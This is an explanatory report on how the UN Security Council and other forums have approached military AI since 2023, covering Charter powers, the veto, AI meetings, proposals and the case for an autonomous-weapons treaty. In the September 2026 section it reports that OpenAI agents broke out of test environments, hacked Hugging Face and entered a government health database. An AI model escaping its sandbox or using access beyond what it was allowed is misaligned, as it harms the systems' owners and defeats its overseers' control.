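# International cooperation on military AI: what the UN Security Council has proposed and what a framework would need to do

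## The Security Council, military AI and the forums that deal with it

International cooperation on military AI is the effort by states to agree on how their armed forces may use artificial intelligence, and how to keep that use from starting or widening wars. No single body is in charge. The United Nations Security Council has held meetings on AI since 2023, but talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, the UN General Assembly has its own process on military AI, and some governments work through summits outside the UN. The legal powers of these bodies differ greatly, and the Security Council's are the strongest, at least formally.

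### The Council's powers

The UN Security Council has five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Russia's own Security Council, a separate national body, met with President Vladimir Putin in December 2020 to discuss threats from military AI, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News reported.

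Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, member states give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they also "agree to accept and carry out" its decisions (United Nations, 2016). Few other international bodies can bind a state that voted against a decision or had no vote on it.

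Chapter VI of the UN Charter covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. It allows the Security Council to investigate any situation that could cause friction between states and recommend a way to resolve it. Chapter VII covers enforcement. Under Article 39, in the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, the Council must first determine that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* confirms this requirement. The Council can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, it can authorise military action under Article 42.

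The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Its drafters had in mind one state attacking another, but the Council has since applied the phrase much more broadly. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, gives two examples from public health in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it called the Covid-19 pandemic only "likely to endanger" peace, the weaker language of Chapter VI.

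Software could presumably qualify as a threat to the peace under Article 39 if a biological virus can. The International Court of Justice has held that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed", and Security Council Report treats the Council's findings under Article 39 as more political than legal. Some legal writers read "other means of communication" in Article 41 as covering digital networks, which would let the Council order a state's connections cut.

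The obstacle is the voting rule, which requires nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (UN News, 2024) recounts that several drafts have failed since the Gaza war began in October 2023, some for want of nine votes and others by veto. If a majority wanted to stop all transfers of a certain autonomous weapon to a country at war, it would need to find a threat to the peace, decide on an embargo under Article 41, and get both past all five permanent members, any of which might make the weapon or be arming the country. A commentator in The National (2026) argued that the power to define a threat therefore cannot be separated from the interests of the five. The objection is especially strong for AI because the United States and China, the two leading developers,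 both hold a veto, so the Council could in principle impose rules on almost everyone except the states whose military AI matters most.

The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, so the Council can discuss AI fairly often while agreeing on very little about it. The presidency rotates each month, and a member that cares about the subject can schedule a debate during its month.

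Cyberattacks are the closest precedent, and they suggest that states are reluctant to invoke Article 39 even over incidents they consider serious. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over what it described as a heavy cyberattack on its government systems, and informed the Council. Lebanon wrote to the Council in September 2024 about the remote detonation of communication devices, which had killed civilians and injured many people, and got an emergency meeting. Yet few of the letters that Security Council Report examined invoke Article 39, and none of its main examples describes the incident as an "armed attack", the term that triggers the right of self-defence. How Article 39 applies to AI is even less settled. *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026 by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the article's meaning for AI among five gaps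 in the Council's readiness.

### What counts as a decision of the Council

News reports often say that "the Security Council" has called for something on AI when the call came from one ambassador, or from the UN secretary-general, speaking in the Council's chamber. How much weight such a claim deserves depends on the kind of text behind it. The United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council* sets out how members adopt each formal type. The table ranks the main types, with the less formal products of a meeting at the bottom.

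| Output | How it comes about | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | At least nine votes in a public meeting, with no veto | Can bind all UN members, where the Council "decides" something; other passages only urge or recommend |
| Presidential statement | Consensus of all 15; the president reads it out in a public meeting | Official position of the whole Council, seldom with any obligation in it |
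| Press statement | Consensus of all 15; the president reads it to the press | Shared view of the members, in the least formal of the agreed formats |
| Debate, chair's summary or joint statement by some members | No adoption by the Council | Binds nobody; speakers and signatories commit only themselves |

The ranking reflects political weight, and the legal position is slightly less clear. CFR Education's *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (UNSC)*, a teaching guide from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the usual view that presidential statements are not binding. Sievers and Daws, who wrote a standard handbook on Council procedure, disagree in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language* (2016). They point out that the Charter never uses the word "resolution" and refers only to "decisions". They argue that a text's content determines its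 force, whatever its format, and they list several presidential statements from 2015 in which the Council "demands" something, including the release of the schoolgirls Boko Haram had abducted in Chibok. Their legal argument is the stronger one, but they concede that members put most mandatory provisions into resolutions because resolutions are widely thought to carry more weight.

The dispute has so far made no practical difference for AI. By March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text on technology as a subject in its own right, a presidential statement on scientific developments that Switzerland drafted in October 2024. The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) contains no demands, does not use the words "artificial intelligence", and does not refer to armed forces or weapons. In it, the members commit to taking scientific advances into account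 "more systematically, where appropriate", and in line with the Council's mandate.

The procedure tends to produce wording like that. Switzerland put its draft under a "silence procedure", in which the text goes through unless a member objects before a deadline (Security Council Report, 2024). Any of the 15 members, including the elected ones, can therefore block a text that needs consensus, whereas only the five permanent members can block a resolution alone. In 2021, Estonia sounded out the other members on a presidential statement about cybersecurity. They liked its aims but disagreed over how international law applies in cyberspace, and some feared getting ahead of talks in the General Assembly, so Estonia gave up on the statement.

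Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012) found that Council members usually turn to a long press statement when they cannot agree on a more formal text, or expect that they will not. On AI, however, a press statement has been more explicit than the Council's more formal texts. In September 2026, on the 25th anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001, all 15 members agreed a press statement calling for an effective system to counter terrorists' use of drones, social media and artificial intelligence, according to The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists*. Terrorism is one of the few subjects on which the members still agree readily, and the statement does not address their own military use of AI.

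Proposals that speakers make to the Security Council are not the Council's own position. At an open debate in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a legally binding ban, by 2026, on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A year later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that bodies like it should share best practices and not set up "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

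The same caution applies to statements by groups of members. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued one on AI on 31 December 2025, which Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses, but four of the 15 members do not represent the Council's view. Of the 23 thematic meetings on technology that Security Council Report counted from late 2016 to 2025, nearly two thirds were "Arria-formula" meetings, which are informal, can be convened by any member and lead to no formal decision. In 2026 Greece and Latvia, with eight other members, set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, as the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad's *مجلس الأمن يبحث اليوم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي والتقنيات الناشئة على أمن الملاحة* reported. A formal subsidiary body would need agreement among the permanent members, which the Center on International Cooperation considers out of reach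 for now.

### What military AI includes

UN members have never agreed on a definition of AI. According to Security Council Report, the UN generally uses the term for systems that learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at a level people associate with human intelligence. Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from ordering spare parts to choosing and striking targets. Most of these uses are routine, and states mainly argue about three kinds of system.

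A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. One example is Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. The software analyzes intelligence and proposes buildings and other sites to strike, and officers approve or reject them.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, a drone with a warhead, fits the definition. Its operators launch it towards an area without choosing a particular radar to attack. It circles there until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives into the source.

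A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually developed by a private company. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave its personnel access to Google's Gemini for work such as research and drafting documents.

The Harpy has been in service since the 1990s and does not need a modern AI model, while a soldier may use Gemini for work that involves no weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover most military use of frontier models, and controls on frontier models would not cover the Harpy. The two categories can also overlap, since an army can build a frontier model into the software that recommends its targets. Guterres told the Security Council in December 2024 that algorithms had reportedly already played a part in life-and-death decisions, from intelligence assessments to the selection of targets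 (*Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*).

Existing international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and it obliges commanders to take precautions, such as checking that a target is what they believe it to be. States broadly accept that these rules cover AI. They disagree about whether the rules are enough, partly because many AI systems are "black boxes" whose outputs even experts struggle to explain. An officer who cannot tell why the software marked a building has less basis for judging whether to strike it. Some governments, however, argue that AI could help armies comply with the law by improving precautions and the protection of civilians.

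### The other forums

The General Assembly includes all 193 UN members, each with one vote and no veto. It can debate nearly anything, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and under the Charter it must refer to the Security Council any question of peace and security that requires action. Its First Committee prepares the resolutions on disarmament and international security. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, under which governments submit their views for a report by the secretary-general. Russia's submission is *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*.

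Many states want rule-making on AI to stay with the General Assembly. Before Latvia took over the Security Council's presidency in November 2026, its ambassador said that the Council did not intend to create global rules for AI and that this task remained with the Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Russia has gone further, questioning how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate.

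Autonomous weapons have their own forum, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The group meets in Geneva and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In the Council's November 2026 debate, India said it wanted to deal with these weapons under the CCW, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

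Outside the UN, governments have met since 2023 at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to agree on non-binding principles for all military uses of AI. General AI summits sometimes address the subject too. The Paris summit in February 2025 endorsed a declaration on keeping human control in AI-enabled weapons (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025).

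The Assembly created two bodies in 2025 to deal with AI in general. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others exchange ideas, with formal sessions in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. Neither body can oblige a state to do anything. Members of the Scientific Panel have briefed the Council, but the Center on International Cooperation found in September 2026 that the Council still had no systematic way to draw on the expertise that the rest of the UN was building up.

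## What the Security Council has said and proposed since 2023

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and has come back to the subject every year since. Technology has no permanent place on its agenda, as Security Council Report observes, so each meeting has depended on the initiative of individual members. These were the main ones:

| Date | Convener and format | Who briefed |
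|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom, briefing | António Guterres, UN secretary-general; Jack Clark, Anthropic; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 19 December 2024 | United States, briefing | Guterres; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University; Yann LeCun, Meta |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea, open debate | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal; Yejin Choi, Stanford University |
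| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue during France's presidency | Closed meeting |
| 23 September 2026 | France, ministerial briefing | Bengio; Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Sam Altman, OpenAI; Clément Delangue, Hugging Face |
| 29 October 2026 | Greece, open debate on maritime security | Earle Courtenay Rattray, Guterres's chief of staff; Fareed Zakaria, journalist; Michael Bletsas, Greece's cybersecurity authority |
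| 24 November 2026 | Latvia, open debate | Guterres; Mirjana Spoljaric, International Committee of the Red Cross; Jenna Russo, International Peace Institute; Frederick Humphries, Microsoft |

Normally only the Council's members and the experts they invite speak at a briefing. Other UN members can also speak in an open debate, and representatives of 85 states took part in the one in November 2026, according to Huế ngày nay's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026).

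### 2023 and 2024: a new UN body and shared tests

At the first meeting, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to help govern AI, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. He said the entity could take inspiration from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

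These organisations do very different work. The atomic energy agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, and it can report a violator to the Security Council. The aviation organisation sets technical standards that governments write into their own law, and it audits how well they do so. The climate panel assesses published research and has no power over anyone. A UN body for AI could therefore be anything from an inspectorate with access to data centres to a committee of scientists. Guterres did not pick one, but he described fairly modest functions. The entity would gather expertise, make it available to governments and support joint work on AI tools for development.

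None of the three is an obvious template for military AI. The aviation treaty covers only civil aircraft, and the atomic agency does not inspect the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the Council's five permanent members. Guterres himself mentioned other difficulties, saying that powerful AI models were already widely available, that private companies lead the field to a degree that has few parallels in other strategic technologies, and that AI tools can move around the world leaving very little trace. Inspectors would find AI models harder to account for than uranium, because a government can copy a model without outsiders noticing.

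Clark, a co-founder of the US AI company Anthropic, made a narrower request, that governments develop reliable ways to test AI systems. He wanted this because a system that improves the understanding of biology can also help someone build a biological weapon, and because people keep finding unexpected uses for these systems. He argued that without such tests, governments would leave the future to a small group of companies.

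Zeng's warning applied more directly to armies. He told members that current AI processes information without real understanding, so nobody can trust it as a responsible agent that helps humans make decisions. Taken literally, this would be an argument against decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Most governments did not go that far. Many members wanted the use of autonomous weapons to require a human decision, and the United Arab Emirates asked for commonly agreed rules "before it is too late", but Ecuador rejected the militarisation of AI altogether. Brazil thought the Council should be ready to respond to incidents involving AI, but warned that concentrating discussion there would treat the whole subject as a security matter.

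By the time the United States convened the second briefing, in December 2024, the climate panel had become the leading model. Governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact, adopted that September, to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Guterres urged them to do it quickly, and Ecuador's foreign minister called a body like the climate panel an "interesting" option, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. The General Assembly created both bodies the following year, carrying out one of the institutional proposals made in the Council, but Security Council Report notes that their remit is limited to the non-military domain.

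The two scientists who briefed the Council in December 2024 proposed more practical projects. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed a multilateral research institute made up of a network of centres, which would pool countries' resources and set norms for developing AI responsibly. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wanted governments and companies to place supercomputers in several regions and use them to train one free, open model together. He also asked governments to harmonise their regulations so that they would not hinder open-source models. Neither project would restrain armies' use of AI, and any army could download a capable open model.

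The Council's invited experts also disagreed about the danger. In 2023 Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. LeCun told members 17 months later that there was "no evidence" that current AI posed any existential risk. Diplomats cannot settle such a dispute themselves, which is a good argument for the shared tests that Clark had asked for. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told the same meeting as LeCun that governments had made a start a month earlier by launching an international network of AI safety institutes to set benchmarks for testing.

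### September 2025: what the Council itself might do

South Korea convened the Council's first open debate on AI. According to the United Nations, the debate's stated aims included considering what role the Council could play. Several speakers made suggestions, most of them modest. Slovenia wanted regular briefings by the secretary-general and a place for AI risks on the agenda. Somalia asked for monitoring of new threats and investment in early-warning systems. Singapore thought the Council could coordinate the international response to a conflict that AI had intensified.

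Others wanted the Council to influence how armies behave. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, said the Council could promote safeguards that retain "human agency in military uses" and help ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. President Karol Nawrocki of Poland went furthest. He said the Council could take the lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and then enforce them, the United Nations reported.

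Morocco made perhaps the most practical suggestion for a binding text, asking the Council to consider something like resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, requires every state to pass and enforce laws against such groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. All five permanent members have an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists, so such a text could conceivably escape a veto. It would be harder to apply than resolution 1540, because states can hardly lock up software that millions of people use at work the way they lock up plutonium. It would also place no new limits on states' armed forces.

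The briefers mostly spoke about civilian AI. Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern machine learning, said that researchers still did not know how to design AI that would not harm people and would always follow instructions. He asked for much more safety research and substantial government oversight. Choi, a Stanford computer scientist, was more worried that a handful of companies in a few countries build all the most advanced models, and proposed smaller systems that need far less data.

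Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and added that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, claimed that the recent conflict with India was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and fast dual-capable cruise missiles against another. This claim comes from a party to the conflict and warrants some caution. Asif also made the more general argument that AI shortens the time leaders have to decide and so leaves less room for diplomacy. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, made a similar point about miscalculation and unintended escalation.

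The United States rejected any centralised international control of AI, and Russia doubted that the Council was the right place for such a broad topic. France and Sierra Leone favoured a role for the Council but insisted that it should complement the work of other UN bodies.

### September 2026: the developers address the Council

On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal interactive dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to the Center on International Cooperation. All 15 members attend such dialogues, and the Council's president chairs them. But the dialogues are closed, do not appear in the programme of work and leave little public record.

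The meeting three weeks later was much more visible. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a potential loss of human control. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health database.

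France argued that this was the Council's business because AI makes expert knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, especially in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. That argument ties AI to threats the Council already deals with, and is probably easier to defend than a claim that AI in general endangers the peace.

The briefers brought these proposals:

- Bengio, by now co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, called for the licensing of frontier AI, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Under a licensing system a company typically needs a regulator's permission before it may develop or release a product.
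- Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed several international agreements, among them a ban on using AI to create biological weapons and standards for testing new models, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. He also said that Anthropic would slow down as much as it had to for each technology it released to be safe.
- Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more general appeal. Countries that compete and do not much like each other had cooperated over powerful new technologies before, he argued, and should do so again, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

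Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had used AI to fight off the attack by OpenAI's agents and had chosen a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, The Indian Express reported. His account complicates the case for restrictions, because limits meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders, who may then turn to a supplier in another country. Common standards for testing or licensing would need to address this problem, since a standard that only some countries apply will push users towards suppliers in the others.

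Britain's foreign secretary set out the fullest programme from a member state in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It called for rigorous testing of frontier models, enough access for governments to see what AI companies are doing, and stronger defences against the incidents that testing fails to prevent. Britain also wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Although it is a permanent member of the Security Council and took the warnings seriously, it planned to do a good part of its work on AI outside the Council, through its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

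These proposals dealt mainly with companies and their models. Under licensing, a government would learn what Anthropic or OpenAI was about to release, but not how a foreign army chooses its targets. The biological weapons ban comes closest to a limit on armed forces, though the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means. RMF24 reported that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China's ambassador asked for closer cooperation across borders.

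### October and November 2026: shipping, conflict and Guterres's three risks

In October, Greece took up a narrower subject, new technology and maritime security. At the time, ships were avoiding or struggling through several dangerous waterways, and the Strait of Hormuz was under blockade. Greece's ambassador, Aglaia Balta, said the aim was to work out how responsible use of new technologies could strengthen existing capabilities, according to Infobae's *Grecia centra su presidencia del Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU* (2026). Greece warned in its concept note that cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyber tools could allow groups with little conventional military strength to disrupt trade on a large scale, Sada El-Balad reported. AI could also help coastguards combine satellite images with sensor data and spot suspicious vessels early.

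Speakers mostly proposed practical remedies. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said that technology "alone is not a strategy" and asked for cooperation, information sharing and investment, according to the Greek site iefimerida (2026). The European Union's ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, insisted that AI at sea must stay under human control and comply fully with international law. Mitsotakis also attacked an agreement between Turkey and Libya on their maritime boundary, which Greece considers illegal. Speakers often raise national disputes in debates on a theme, because they can connect almost any dispute to it.

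Latvia's debate in November returned to armed conflict as a whole. President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired it, and the programme ran from early warning and mediation to peacekeeping and recovery after wars, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). Guterres used it to give his most complete account of the subject so far. Yeni Şafak reported that he identified three main risks to international peace:

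1. Armed forces are using AI more and more to gather intelligence and select targets, and increasingly autonomous weapons are coming within reach of armed groups as well as states.
2. AI speeds up disinformation. A fabricated voice or video can derail a peace process or incite violence, and many such attacks aim to silence women in politics and peacemaking.
3. Commercial interests and rivalry between states are driving an "uncontrolled race". Its demand for energy, water and minerals creates new tensions, while developing countries have little influence over the result.

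Only the first of these is strictly about military AI. The second concerns the conditions for ending a war, and much of the third is economic policy. States wary of a wider role for the Council will not want it to handle economic policy.

Guterres said less about a new UN entity than he had in 2023, presumably because the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue now existed, and he asked governments to strengthen both. He also wanted common standards for advanced AI systems, shared methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and safeguards under credible, independent oversight. Together these would amount to a multilateral system of risk management. Governments would first agree on what a safe system has to achieve, then test for it in the same way so that results could be compared across countries. Someone other than the developer would check that the safeguards worked.

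Guterres compared this with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where oversight and accountability led the public to trust powerful technologies. The comparison is persuasive for civilian AI but weaker for military AI, because an air force has military reasons to refuse inspections that an airline has commercial reasons to accept. He also told technology companies to recognise that they might bear legal responsibility when their products contribute to violations of international law. That responsibility could affect some military uses of AI through the firms that supply the software.

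Guterres's wording on nuclear weapons has varied. In December 2024 he told the Council that governments must avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs". In September 2025, and again in November 2026, he asked that the decision to use them rest with humans. Read literally, the first wording would keep AI out of the whole nuclear system, including the software that analyses radar and satellite data for signs of an attack. The later wording would allow AI in that system as long as a person takes the final decision. This is much easier for a nuclear power to accept, but that person might have only a few minutes to decide, based on a machine's warning.

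He also proposed urgent confidence-building measures, including direct channels of communication between states, to prevent miscalculation and escalation. A government could use such a channel to ask another whether an alarming event was an attack, a test or a malfunction before responding. Of all his proposals, this one requires the least of states, because they could set up a channel without agreeing on a definition of AI, accepting inspections or limiting their weapons. He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities bear the greatest responsibility, according to the Iranian outlet Javan Online (2026).

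Other speakers in November kept to more general principles. India listed four "considerations": technology should remain human-centred, its use in conflict should respect sovereignty and international law, states should deal with misuse, and new technology should not deepen inequality. Vietnam asked for meaningful human control, risk assessment, transparency and accountability for AI systems tied to decisions on the use of force, according to SGGP's *Vietnam ready to join UN states in responsible use of emerging technologies* (2026). SGGP also reported that speakers shared themes including human oversight, respect for humanitarian law and the need for stronger international cooperation.

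### What the Council has actually adopted

The Council has not adopted any of these proposals. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies*, a selective list, includes only one presidential statement, from October 2024, on scientific developments. Reports of the meetings since then mention no resolution, presidential statement or press statement on military AI.

Most speakers therefore agree that cooperation is essential, but the Council has made no decision to that effect. The speakers also mean different things by cooperation. Amodei told the Council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone, and he meant cooperation through international agreements. Guterres wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and independent oversight of advanced systems. Kratsios was content for governments to share best practices so that each could build its own capacity. All three can call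 for cooperation without agreeing on anything a government would need to do.

The negotiations over the 2024 statement show where the Council's agreement stops. Switzerland's earlier drafts apparently encouraged the secretary-general to cover scientific advances, where appropriate, in reports on the countries the Council deals with, and referred to expert advice and to partnerships with scientists who could supply the Council with evidence. Members removed all of this. They also dropped a reference to the need to "anticipate" the effects of science, keeping only the promise to take them into account. The four members that issued their own statement on AI in December 2025 urged the Council to "anticipate, assess and address" emerging risks, using the word that members had dropped in 2024.

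The Council did take an official position on terrorism and new technology, in a presidential statement that all 15 members agreed to on 11 September 2026. The Siasat Daily called it a press statement, but Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), a Greek news agency report carried by Newsbeast (2026) and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) all call it a presidential statement. *Security Council LIVE* adds that it was the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years and that members reportedly had tense talks over the naming of groups and the language on technology.

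In the statement, members expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, including the internet, cryptocurrencies and drones, to recruit, incite, raise money and plan attacks. They stressed that states must cooperate to prevent and counter such uses. The Siasat Daily also quoted a passage that names artificial intelligence, but neither Xinhua nor Newsbeast reported that wording. Either way, the Council has formally endorsed cooperation against terrorists' use of new technology, but not on the technology of its members' own armies, where any commitment would bind the members negotiating it.

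The Council has debated military AI for three years without adopting a text, which is not unusually slow for it. It first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first general resolution on them in 2013. In the meantime it dealt with such weapons case by case, imposing arms embargoes and sending experts to investigate violations. Security Council Report suggests this history as a possible guide for cyber threats, with the General Assembly writing the general rules and the Council applying them to particular conflicts. A similar arrangement could work for AI, although the Assembly would first have to write the rules.

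### Five gaps, and the case for using existing tools

In *Aware but Unwired*, its study from September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation tried to explain why so much discussion has changed so little. The founders designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors whose conduct others can attribute to them, and to threats that its members can recognise. Conflicts that involve AI often lack these features. A private company may have supplied the software, outsiders may be unable to observe how it works, and the parties may dispute who was responsible for a strike and whether the dead were civilians. The Center found five practical gaps:

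1. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks. It hears eminent scientists once or twice a year, at meetings that individual members choose to hold.
2. Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries, although these are the discussions that lead to sanctions and peacekeeping mandates.
3. Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved.
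4. Nobody has worked out properly what AI means for Article 39 of the UN Charter, the trigger for the Council's enforcement powers.
5. The Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as prevention, mediation, peace operations and the monitoring of sanctions.

The third gap may be the hardest to close, as experience with cyberattacks suggests. Investigators who trace a cyberattack to a particular device may still not know who ordered it, and to hold a state responsible they must also show a connection such as control, funding or at least knowing tolerance. Military AI adds a further difficulty. Even when everyone knows whose drone hit a building, they may disagree about whether the mistake lay with the officer, the commander or the software. Guterres told the Council in November that the answer must never be "the algorithm did it", but the Council currently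 has no good way to investigate how the software behaved.

By comparison, the fifth gap looks fairly easy to narrow. Ghana told the Council in 2023 that the UN mission in Libya had used AI to gauge how people there reacted to policies, and Switzerland has helped develop a tool that analysed the records of ten Council meetings. Denmark, Guyana and others have suggested using AI to monitor sanctions and ceasefires. These uses don't threaten any member's arsenal, which probably helps explain why they come up so often in the debates.

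The Center decided against recommending that the Council create a dedicated subsidiary body or a new agenda item, because the permanent members are too divided to agree on either. The Council can begin to close the gaps with the tools it already has. It could hold recurring briefings on AI, include AI risks in the analysis of each country on its agenda, and use its expert mechanisms more to look for violations that involve new technology. Members could also clarify how AI bears on findings under Article 39.

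Council members Greece and Latvia have already taken one step of this kind by setting up an informal expert group, which first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Ten of the Council's 15 members support the group, which is enough to keep it going but does not allow it to speak for the Council. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March 2026, partly because starting one requires no formal decision. Britain launched a similar group on the protection of civilians in 2009. That group meets mainly before the Council renews a peacekeeping mandate, hears from UN officials about problems in the country concerned, and leaves the negotiating to others. Over time, it has helped the Council include the protection of civilians in its texts more systematically.

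Such adaptation could make the Council better informed, and it might in time affect how the Council handles a war in which one side receives AI-guided drones from abroad. It will do little to constrain the permanent members, which can veto any measure to examine their own forces. A formal subsidiary body would face the same obstacle, so the Center loses little by not asking for one.

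## The case for binding international rules

Supporters of a treaty want limits on autonomous weapons that do not depend on the Security Council or on the goodwill of the governments that own the weapons. On 5 October 2023, Computer Weekly reported, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked governments to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. The ICRC is the neutral humanitarian organisation that inspired the Geneva Conventions, and governments tend to take its reading of the law of war seriously even when they reject it. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, want similar rules.

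### The argument for a treaty

The argument for binding rules begins with responsibility. The law of armed conflict places duties on people, such as the commander who must judge whether an attack is lawful. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in November 2026 that objects cannot "be held accountable when things go wrong", according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Hardly anyone disputes this, and an opponent of a binding treaty can reply that the commander who launched the weapon stays responsible.

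The ICRC agrees that the commander stays responsible, but its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) raises a concern about how much the commander can know. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a type of vehicle. The person who switches it on doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike, so they have to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful. That is feasible for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea. It is close to impossible for a drone that spends hours searching a town for fighters, because a fighter who was a lawful target when the drone took off may since have been wounded or be trying to surrender. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, doubts that such weapons can recognize the signs of injury or surrender,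 according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). If they can't, the commander would be formally responsible for a death that nobody could have foreseen.

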